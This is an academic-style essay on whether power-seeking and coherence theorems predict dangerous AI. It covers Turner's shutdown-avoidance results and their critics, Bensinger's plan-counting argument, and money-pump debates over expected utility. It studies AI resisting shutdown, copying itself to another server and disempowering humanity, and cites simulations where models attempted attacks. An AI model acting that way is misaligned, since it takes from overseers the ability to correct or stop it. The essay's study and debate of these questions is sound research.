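Turner and colleagues take a reward function and permute its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that one action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the permuted versions favour the first action as favour the second.

The theorem about keeping options open concerns an agent choosing between two actions, each of which leads to states that the agent can't reach otherwise. If we can relabel the states so that every future available after the second action becomes one available after the first, then the first action tends to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. If the first action also offers a further future that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same can't be said of the second action. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, a similar result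 requires comparing only the states in which the agent could end up.

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on which of the three end states it settles in, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Reward for being off | Reward at the bench | Reward at the window | Best choice at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
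| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is optimal in four of the six permutations. The proof is that whenever being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with either the bench's or the window's makes entering the room optimal. Each permutation that favours switching off therefore gives two that favour entering the room. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, count a case of the same form from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die to a ghost at once, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple.

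To forecast what the robot will do, we also need to know how likely each row is. The theorem is true in each of the following three cases, but the forecasts differ. If the six rows are equally likely, the robot enters the room with probability 2/3. If its developers always assign the highest reward to being off, only the top two rows can occur, and the probability is 0. If they always assign the lowest reward to being off, the probability is 1.

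Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some rewards than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

A commenter on the theorems gave a more extreme example. An agent can stop a game at any of a million steps, and its reward function gives a reward for stopping at exactly one of them. When the agent reaches step 436, going on is optimal under 999,564 of the million possible reward functions, and stopping is optimal under only one. A developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can still choose that one.

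A defender can reply that nobody wants to buy a robot that always switches itself off. Developers build robots to work at benches, so they will choose rewards for which entering the room is best, and a robot trained that way may have a reason to avoid being off. This is a good reason to expect some avoidance of shutdown, but it relies on what customers want and not on the count. It would be equally good if the robot had a hundred ways of being idle and only one workbench.

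### Thorstad's objections

The robot that enters the room takes nothing away from anyone. Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters later in that argument. If an AI were already trying to disempower us, the theorem would give us a reason to doubt that switching it off would work, but it gives us no reason to think that the AI would try in the first place. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also does better if it stays in a good position to do so.

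Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. The gap between seeking power and disempowering others is narrower when people are trying to switch an agent off, because the agent has to get round them somehow. But hiding a copy of itself on another server might be enough, and that is far from taking control of the world.

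Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has five states and the room still has its two. If all seven have different rewards, a Dreamland state has the highest reward in 5 out of every 7 permutations of the rewards. By the theorem, going to Dreamland and staying there is now optimal for most permutations, for the same reason that staying in the room was before.

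Thorstad thinks this presents a dilemma. Someone who accepts the result must also accept that giving an AI a large enough Dreamland is an easy way to make it safe. Someone who rejects it will probably say that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but anyone who gives it no longer treats every permutation as equally relevant, and the argument that shutdown is unlikely relies on treating them that way.

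The conclusion plausibly holds for goals that concern things that vary among the states outside Dreamland. An agent that wants paperclips, cured patients, or a high share price will find many different amounts of these things outside Dreamland and none inside it. But defending the conclusion this way requires a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to make such a claim unnecessary.

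Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't learn what an agent will do by permuting its values, since it acts on the values it has. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 possible permutations favour a crime, but listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

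On a more charitable reading, the permutations describe agents we could easily have built instead. An agent that accepts shutdown would then be a lucky accident, because slightly different training would have produced one that resists. Thorstad replies that it is no accident that he doesn't value robbing old ladies, because his upbringing made him very unlikely to value it. He expects a superintelligence to learn, even from imperfect training, that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. His point about upbringing is enough to defeat the inference from the count. His claim about superintelligence is a forecast about training, and it needs evidence as much as the pessimist's forecast does.

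### Machines that people can redirect

The 2021 theorem assumes optimal policies, which real AI systems don't follow. Turner and Tadepalli remove this assumption. They consider any decision procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting the setting can turn every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. If there are *n* ways of doing this that never produce the same setting twice, the procedure favours B under at least *n* times as many permutations as it favours A. For the robot, *n* is 2, because we can swap the reward for being off with either of the other two rewards.

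The robot doesn't have to maximize reward for the result to hold. If it always chose the end state with the *lowest* reward, it would still enter the room in four of the six rows. If it picked an end state at random, it would enter with probability 2/3 in every row. The theorem doesn't cover what Turner and Tadepalli call a "stubborn" chooser, such as a robot that switches itself off whatever its rewards are.

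Turner and Tadepalli illustrate retargetability with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose a training algorithm can explore that far, and a developer rewards the agent more for the key than for the sword. The agent may stay in the first room. If the developer swaps the two rewards, the agent leaves to get the sword. DQN, an early training algorithm, explored too poorly to produce an agent that left the first room, so no change of rewards could redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are easier to redirect, because being useful for many different tasks is part of what makes an algorithm good.

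This makes the bridge premise much easier to believe. We no longer have to suppose that an AI acts optimally, only that changing its settings changes which outcomes it brings about. Companies want this property because they sell one model to customers with very different purposes. But it also helps developers, because someone who can find a safe setting gets a safe outcome, however many unsafe settings there are. Developers can also try to fix one aspect of a system's behavior and leave the rest adjustable, so that it does whatever task a customer gives it but accepts shutdown during all of them. The cases Turner and Tadepalli exclude from their warning include systems that aren't retargetable and systems aligned with human interests.

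### Turner's change of mind

Turner later came to think that the original focus on optimal policies was a mistake. In an online exchange, another researcher had argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complicated and has little to do with how agents behave. The critic's example was that if human neurons were arranged optimally for having descendants, we would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that the optimal case was a simpler problem to solve first, as a physicist might start with an idealized model. Turner has since added a note to that reply, saying that the critic was right and that failing to listen was a serious error.

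In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues remark that there is a policy by which you choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The example points to the difficulty, because a measure of power based on optimal policies counts every option that exists, including those the agent would never find. The appendix proposes a different measure, based on the best policy the agent knows about.

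Turner's other reason is that the theorems treat a reward function as a description of the agent's goal, whereas in current training methods a reward mainly determines how strongly training reinforces what the network has just done. A network trained this way may behave well without having reward, or anything closely resembling it, as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point in a footnote. If this is right, permuting the rewards changes what training reinforces, and we need a further theory to predict what the network learns as a result.

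Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an AI represents internally and plans to achieve, so they may apply to future systems that have such goals. To use the theorems for a forecast, we would have to find out whether a system has goals of that kind and how likely its training was to produce each of them.

### Danger in the plans themselves

We may be able to avoid these questions about goals by counting plans instead. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in the plans, or sequences of actions, that would bring about a state of the world that is hard enough to reach. He says it doesn't come from self-awareness or "something murky about 'agents'".

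Bensinger's example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain as software. He thinks that if we drew a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knew only that it would succeed, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. The task is so hard that succeeding usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. Our bodies, food and air are resources, and we are a threat because we might build a rival AI.

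To reach a conclusion about machines, the argument needs these premises:

1. Nearly all plans that would achieve such a goal would kill everyone, on some suitable weighting. (Partly mathematical, but also empirical, because which plans would work depends on the world)
2. An AI will carry out a plan that achieves such a goal. (Empirical)
3. The AI will arrive at its plan in a way that resembles the random draw. (Empirical)

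Therefore, the AI's plan will very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger states the third premise openly. He claims that, in the important respects, current machine learning will give us something closer to a random draw than to the work of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that human plans reassure us because they are weak or because human minds produced them, and that neither reason will apply to powerful AI. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we should model AI plans as a random draw instead. The conclusion is mislabeled as a necessity only when someone repeats that the danger is "in the task itself" and omits the third premise.

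Turner answered Bensinger's argument in January 2026, saying that people confuse it with instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* favour, while Bensinger's argument is about what most *successful plans* involve. Turner thinks both depend on how an AI makes decisions.

Turner accepts that the world limits everybody's options. Someone in a long hallway, with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other, can't have both in the next few minutes, whatever they want and however they think. In the same way, the world determines how much an AI would lose by restricting itself to safe plans. This loss is often called the alignment tax, and we can write it as

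(chance of success of the best plan) − (chance of success of the best *safe* plan).

Suppose the best plan is dangerous and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while the best safe plan has a 60 per cent chance. The tax is then 30 percentage points. Which plan an AI picks depends on how it chooses among them. An AI that maximizes its chance of success picks the dangerous plan. An AI that first rejects every dangerous plan picks the safe one and fails more often. If nearly all the plans that would work are dangerous, an AI that picks one of them at random will probably pick a dangerous one.

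Turner agrees that the danger lies in the task if there is no safe way to succeed at it, as with torturing everyone for ever. If safe plans work just as well as dangerous ones, the danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses between them. In intermediate cases, both the task and the way the AI chooses matter. Bensinger's weighting of plans by length doesn't avoid the issue, because using it to predict what an AI will do assumes that the AI is more likely to pick some plans than others. Turner doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe, and allows that training an AI very hard for success might by default produce one that picks dangerous plans.

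### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay replied that counting possibilities can explain an outcome well even though exceptions are possible. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an opening with a sliding door, closing the door won't trap nearly all the gas on the left, because hardly any arrangements of the particles have nearly all of them there. With only 100 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance that at least 90 are on the left is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A real container has vastly more particles, so the chance is far smaller.

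You could in principle beat these odds with a device that tracked the particles and opened and closed the door very quickly, letting them through in one direction only. But this possibility is a weak objection to someone who predicts that you will fail. The commenter thinks Turner's argument has the same weakness. If most programs that would lead to brain emulation would also kill everyone, that is a significant fact, and pointing out that an AI could in principle choose one of the others does little to answer it.

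The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't shown AI to be unlike the gas, not that AI is like it. Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the programs rather than the way we select them. The commenter agreed that a bad outcome would be due to how we selected the program, but thought it fair to blame the programs as a first explanation if an even-handed count predicts what happens. The remaining question, how well such a count predicts what developers will get, is empirical.

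The count works for gas because the person closing the door has no influence over where each particle is, and because the particles mix so thoroughly that their starting positions hardly matter. People with different habits and intentions get the same result however they close the door. If AI resembles the gas, differently trained systems should choose similarly dangerous plans when they face the same hard task.

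The little evidence so far counts against the resemblance to door-closers. The eight models in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations attempted attacks at very different rates, and door-closers don't differ like that. But a low rate wasn't always due to a better way of choosing, and the scenarios were much easier than inventing brain emulation. Differences between models could disappear on tasks where safe plans are rare.

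Machine learning also provides a case in which a count gives the wrong answer. Critics of counting arguments, whom Turner quotes with approval, describe a neural network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every question while getting all 992 examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

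Nearly all the possible ways of fitting the example sums get nearly every other sum wrong. Yet the trained network could add numbers it hadn't seen, which would be very unlikely if training picked one of these ways at random. Training therefore strongly favours some ways of fitting the examples over others.

The example doesn't prove that every count will fail. A network's behaviour depends on the values of its parameters, and many combinations of values can produce the same behaviour. There is some evidence that how often training finds a behaviour roughly matches the share of combinations that produce it. A defender of Bensinger's argument could therefore count combinations of parameter values instead of plans. They would need to estimate what share of the combinations that succeed at a hard task do so dangerously, and then check the estimate against trained networks.

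Researchers can also measure the alignment tax directly. They could give AI systems increasingly hard tasks in a closed simulation and compare the success rate when the systems may do anything with the rate when they must leave other people's property and the off switch alone. If the restricted rate falls towards zero as the tasks get harder while the unrestricted rate stays high, safe plans are becoming scarce and the comparison with gas becomes more apt. If the two rates stay close, safe plans exist even for hard tasks, and the danger depends mainly on whether developers can train systems to choose them.

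## Coherence theorems: what they say and what they need

Many of the results about power concern agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted score of an option on one fixed scale of value. Gallow and Tarsney simply assume this, but a widely repeated argument offers a reason to expect it of any advanced AI:

1. An agent that we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is open to exploitation. (Presented as a theorem)
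2. Advanced AI will not be open to exploitation. (Empirical)

Therefore, we will be able to represent advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he wrote that a system can always represent its preferences in this way unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) appeals to "a large family of coherence theorems" that support the same idea. In one example, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. The administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and would each save three people. The same money could have saved 30 lives. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to spend roughly as if a life had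 one consistent price, even without ever thinking of a price.

The example works because the administrator's aim already ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved. The argument about AI also needs a reason why an AI would rank every outcome.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known result in this area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. The theorem has four axioms:

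- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.
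- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when X is unlikely enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*), its utility, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ *p*ₓ(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*ᵧ(*o*)*u*(*o*),

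where *p*ₓ(*o*) and *p*ᵧ(*o*) are the probabilities of *o* in the two lotteries. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, for example, the agent prefers a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome (and otherwise the worst) to the middle one, because 7 is more than 6. It prefers the middle one to a 50 per cent chance of the best, because 5 is less than 6.

The theorem links axioms about preferences to a way of representing those preferences. Trades, losses and exploitation aren't part of it, so it can't show that an agent is worse off for violating an axiom. People who want to show this usually rely on money-pump arguments.

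### Three cents poorer

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of preferences that expose someone to a money pump. Let A, B and C be cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. You can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when you can't taste a difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between A and C, and you prefer the sweeter cup. You therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

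Suppose you hold A, and each of these preferences is strong enough that you would pay a cent to act on it.

| Trade | You give | You get | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and one cent | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | C and one cent | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B and one cent | A | 3 cents |

You now have the cup you started with and are three cents poorer.

If you knew about all three offers in advance, you could avoid this. You would see that the second trade leads to the third, which returns you to A with less money. You prefer C to that outcome, so you would make the first trade and refuse the second.

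Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. You hold A, and a trader asks for one cent to leave you alone. If you refuse, the trader offers you B in exchange for A, at no charge. If you refuse that too, the trader offers you C in exchange for A, also free. You know all this from the start. At the last step you would take C, because you prefer it to A. So at the middle step you would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Your first choice is then between B and keeping A at the cost of a cent. You prefer A to B by more than a cent, so you pay, even though you foresaw every offer.

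Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only on cycles of strict preference like this one. Transitivity also rules out other patterns, such as preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. These patterns and violations of the other axioms need different pumps.

### The theorem that nobody proved

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, posted under the initials EJT, argues that the first premise of the argument about AI isn't a theorem. Thornley states the premise in terms of dominated strategies, where one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying three cents to get your own coffee back is dominated, because you could have refused every trade. According to the premise, theorems show that any agent we can't represent as maximizing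 expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the results that people cite and found none that shows this.

| Result | What it establishes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | We can represent preferences that satisfy certain axioms as maximizing expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
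| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, or mention of dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | No other policy dominates a policy if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A proof of completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

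The complete class theorem comes closest, since it does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley also objects that Omohundro, in a 2007 paper, ignored completeness and continuity when he tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities.

Coherence arguments therefore depend heavily on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so we can't represent it as maximizing expected utility in their sense. Gustafsson also assumes complete preferences in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity.

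### An egg and a wedding album

Completeness requires that an agent facing two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that this is not trivial, even though the agent has to do something, because an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent. We can distinguish this from indifference by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, an extra dollar in one pot will make you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may well still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

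A gap in your preferences seems to make you exploitable. Suppose you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but can't compare the album with either. You start with the egg and the dollar. Someone offers you the album for both, and you may accept, since you don't prefer what you have to the album. They then offer you the egg alone for the album, and you may accept that too. You now have the egg but not the dollar.

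Your preferences didn't require you to make these trades. Thornley suggests never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, you refuse A after giving up A+, so you keep the album and avoid the loss. Your preferences remain incomplete, because you still haven't decided whether the album is better than the egg.

Thornley also argues that the rule never requires you to act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming. Suppose you turn down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. You knew this choice was coming, so you would have taken X if both Y and Z were worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires you to choose Z. This would go against your preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and you would have taken X.

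A commenter on the essay found a problem with the rule. Suppose you refuse to sell a lottery ticket for $100 when it is worth far more on average, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers you $99 for the worthless ticket. The rule forbids you to accept, because $99 is worse than the $100 you turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

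The researcher John Wentworth proposed another rule, under which an agent with incomplete preferences trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following this rule keeps A+ in the example above. But if it starts with A and could trade A for B and then B for A+, it refuses the first trade and misses the dollar. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The essay proposes a rule for choosing over time, meant to let an agent with incomplete preferences avoid foreseeably leaving itself worse off.

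Philosophers had defended incomplete preferences well before this dispute about AI. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires complete preferences. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that someone who can't compare a diving holiday with a safari can still make a rational series of choices between them.

### A dispute about a name

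Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. One replied that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and the others are obviously theorems, that they are about a kind of coherence, and that every theorem has assumptions. The commenter compared Thornley to someone who says there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't hold for every voting system.

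Part of this disagreement is verbal, and Chalmers's subscripts can remove that part. Let a coherence theorem₁ be any theorem that links principles of choice to some consistent pattern of behaviour. Let a coherence theorem₂ be a theorem that every agent we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley grants that there are many coherence theorems₁, so the remaining question is whether there is a coherence theorem₂. One commenter tried to produce one by combining the complete class theorem, a money pump for cyclic preferences, and the claim that a trader could swap goods the agent can't compare in whichever direction was useful, since an agent with no preference wouldn't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would refuse a swap that left it with something worse than an option it had already turned down.

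The comparison with voting helps Thornley more than it helps the critic. If someone claims that every voting system must have a certain defect, describing a system that the theorem doesn't cover is a good reply. Likewise, anyone who concludes that *every* advanced AI will maximize expected utility has to state the assumption of completeness explicitly.

Some of the people Thornley criticizes had qualified their claims. Katja Grace, whom the essay quotes, wrote that agents who depart from expected utility will do worse "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Thornley's objection still applies to this weaker claim, because the rule is meant to protect an agent with incomplete preferences in every situation, including those that never arise.

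Even if the parties agree on what to call the theorems, they still disagree about whether capable agents will have complete preferences, which is an empirical question about minds and machines.

### The best case for completeness

Gustafsson offers a money pump meant to force a loss on anyone with a preferential gap. Suppose you own the egg and can't compare it with the album, even if a few dollars are added to or taken from either one. You know you will face up to four choices.

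| Step | You can take | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | The album | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | Keep the egg |

Gustafsson relies on a principle of precaution. You should take what you can now if going on might leave you with something worse and could not leave you with anything better. At step 4 you might choose either option. At step 3, going on could therefore leave you with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, or with the egg, which is no better, so you take the album. Step 2 is then in effect a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and you might choose either. At step 1, going on could leave you with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, or with the album, which is no better. So you take the egg minus $1, although you could have kept the egg without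 paying.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If you refuse the egg minus $1 at step 1, the rule stops you from taking the egg minus $2 at step 2, so you have no reason to take the egg minus $1 as a precaution. You can end up with the album or the egg without paying anything.

Gustafsson anticipates such replies. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what you can still reach, and calls this Decision-Tree Separability. At step 2 the egg minus $1 is no longer on offer, so having turned it down is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson sees no reason why it should affect your choice. Thornley's rule violates this principle because it makes your choice depend on offers that are no longer available.

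The principle is attractive, since we usually think it foolish to finish a bad meal because we have paid for it. But unlike someone who finishes the meal, someone who follows Thornley's rule gives up nothing they prefer, and they avoid a loss that people who ignore the past may suffer. Gustafsson argues later in the book that sticking to a plan in this way has other problems. A commenter on Thornley's essay also doubts the principle of precaution, because it applies however small the risk is. If you can't compare apples with bananas, it would be odd to insist on a banana now just to avoid a gamble that would probably give you an apple but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving you a slightly worse banana.

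Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the argument about AI needs, as Thornley points out, a version of Decision-Tree Separability about what advanced AI systems *will* do, namely that their choices will not depend on offers they have already turned down. Whether this is true depends on how people build the systems. An agent with a record of its earlier decisions can take them into account, but one that starts each conversation with no record of the last can't follow Thornley's rule across conversations, so a trader could offer it B in the morning and A in the afternoon.

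A second argument for completeness starts from behaviour. Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences and remembers what it has turned down. One commenter argued that this agent would behave just like one with complete preferences, at least after it had made enough choices. Thornley partly agrees. Once you have chosen the egg over the album, you must act as if you preferred the egg to a slightly damaged album. After a sufficiently wide range of choices, you must act as if all your preferences were complete. But Thornley adds that this might take a very long time, or never happen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar complaint about the rule proposed there, which seems to make an agent settle on one plan when it is switched on and then act as if its preferences were complete.

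Another commenter suggested a more exact description, that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences may behave like one that randomly picks a utility function before each game and maximizes it until the game ends. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched a known theorem. If so, a weaker result holds without completeness. It would partly support people who expect advanced AI to maximize expected utility, because the agent does so within each game. It would also limit what they can predict, because an agent that maximizes different functions in different games doesn't have one fixed scale of value.

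A defender of completeness can also argue that clever agents will fill the gaps in their own preferences. Faced with an important choice, an advanced AI could work out which option is more valuable. Gustafsson adds that it wouldn't need to store a verdict on every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers. It would only need a procedure for reaching a verdict when a choice comes up. But a procedure can always pick an option without ranking the options, as the egg with the extra dollar shows. Training might also leave gaps. One commenter mentions that an AI might pick up incomplete preferences from the people it learns from, or that its developers might train it to do nothing in situations unlike those in its training.

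### How much foresight an AI has

Transitivity may be easier to support than completeness. In one commenter's example, an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it happens to pick C. It then pays a penny to replace C with B, and another to replace B with A. It has paid two pennies for A, which it could have chosen at the start for nothing.

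Thornley replied that an agent who knew about the later offers would see that picking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would pick A. The commenter then added a one-penny charge for picking A at the start. The agent still picks A, so it pays a penny to avoid a choice that would have given it more options. Thornley admitted that this looks irrational, but denied that the agent follows a dominated strategy.

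More importantly, Thornley has become less sure that we can assume such foresight when predicting what AI systems will do. Philosophers assume it because an agent who loses money to a better-informed trader may only lack information. But this doesn't justify the assumption in a forecast, since a real AI that loses money through ignorance has still lost it. Thornley concedes that without the assumption, this money pump may give us a reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences.

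### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines both premises of the argument when it is used to predict behaviour. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose, so he doesn't share Thornley's main objection. But he thinks the first premise fails anyway because nobody has found a money pump for continuity.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any chance of C, however small, to get A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, or a risk of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or one in a trillion. This is strange, but the agent gets something for its penny, so the payment isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson too calls the argument for continuity, which rules out such preferences, only "almost a money-pump argument". Bales adds that a capable AI might have such preferences. If it gave infinite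 weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, it would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of that suffering.

Continuity is a fairly technical axiom, and some models of rational choice do without it. Bales's doubts about the second premise, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, matter more. The premise has some support, since developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, customers will abandon incompetent ones, and AI will help to improve AI. If exploitability makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce it.

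But competition hasn't removed exploitable preferences from organizations. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board's three members rank three plans from best to worst. Alice's order is Z, X, Y; Bob's is X, Y, Z; and Carol's is Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has cyclic preferences although none of its members does. Boards still vote, presumably because hardly anyone manages to exploit the cycles or because voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

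Bales argues that the same could hold for AI. Exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to take advantage, and can make the necessary offers. An agent that satisfied every axiom could still be exploited through lies, threats and trades with better-informed parties, which is how people are usually exploited. Removing exploitable preferences also takes effort that developers could spend on other things, such as teaching the system about finance, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable.

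If a flaw would lose $100, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that anybody ever exploits it, removing it is worth one cent. But a company may run a million copies of the same system, which makes removing the flaw from all of them worth $10,000. Somebody who studies one copy can also look for flaws that the others share, and Bales mentions in a note that access to an AI's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely. So the pressure to avoid exploitation could be much stronger for AI than for company boards, at least where money changes hands.

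Bales concludes that AI systems will probably be pushed towards behaving *more like* expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they often meet where exploitation is a serious risk. Yudkowsky similarly accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful AI may still look coherent to us because we wouldn't be clever enough to notice its inconsistencies. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the original conclusion, but it is about the ability gap between humans and AI, which we can't measure with a theorem about preferences. Bales also worries that merely saying an AI maximizes *some* utility function may not rule out any behaviour.

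### Mathematics, norms and predictions

The argument from exploitation combines claims of different kinds, and they need different support.

| Claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have an expected utility representation | Mathematics | Read the proof |
| An agent with cyclic preferences that reasons as Gustafsson describes pays for what it already had | Mathematics | Work through the offers |
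| Preferences that could lead to such a loss are irrational, even if nobody ever makes the offers | Norm of rationality | Philosophical argument |
| Offers that an agent has turned down should not affect its later choices | Norm of rationality | Philosophical argument |
| Offers that an AI has turned down will not affect its later choices | Prediction | Vary the earlier offers and watch the later choices |
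| Capable AI systems will have complete preferences | Prediction | Improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes |
| Training and competition will remove exploitable preferences | Prediction | Try to exploit systems of increasing ability |

Gustafsson states that his book is about norms. He holds that the likelihood of facing a money pump is irrelevant, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. He also says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Likely effects do matter for a forecast, however, since developers and competitors can respond only to losses that occur or that they foresee.

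The norms are controversial. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* disputes Isaac Levi's view that arguments from a sequence of choices have no validity. If everyone came to agree with Gustafsson, we could call an AI with incomplete preferences irrational. But we would still have to find out what training does before we could predict that nobody will build such an AI, or that it will change its preferences once it becomes capable enough.

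Researchers could study this directly by giving an AI agent many choices between things that are hard to compare, such as saving a user's time and protecting a stranger's privacy, and then slightly improving one of the options. If the improvement shifts the agent's choice every time, the agent is behaving as if it were indifferent. If only large improvements shift its choice, it seems to have preferential gaps. Researchers could then offer it a chain of trades like the one from A+ to B to A, with and without a record of its earlier choices, and repeat the experiment with more capable models. If the more capable models had fewer avoidable losses, that would support the second premise, that advanced AI won't be exploitable. It would support the conclusion about expected utility only if the gaps also disappeared, because an agent that has gaps but remembers what it has turned down can avoid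 the same losses.

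## Whether "the agent maximizes utility" says anything

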